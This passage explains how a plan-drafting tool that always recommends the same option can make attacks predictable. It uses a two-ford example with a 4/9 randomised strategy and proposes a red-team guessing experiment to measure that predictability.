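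A better plan can also lose its advantage if the enemy can predict it. Suppose the enemy can guard only one of two fords. An attack across the northern ford succeeds 90% of the time if it is unguarded, and one across the southern ford 80%. An attack across a guarded ford succeeds 40% of the time. Experts who don't know which ford is guarded will probably prefer the northern plan every time, and the tool may always recommend it too. If every staff follows the tool's drafts, an enemy who notices the pattern will guard the northern ford, and attacks will succeed only 40% of the time. If staffs instead chose at random, with a 4/9 chance of picking north, they would succeed about 62% of the time whichever ford the enemy guarded.

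The experimenter can measure directly whether the draft made plans easier for an enemy to predict. A team playing the enemy reads half the plans from the staffs that had the draft, then guesses where each of the remaining staffs in that group will attack. A second team does the same for the staffs that had no draft. If the first team guesses right for 9 of 10 staffs and the second for 5 of 10, the draft probably made the plans easier to predict, even if the judges rated them highly.
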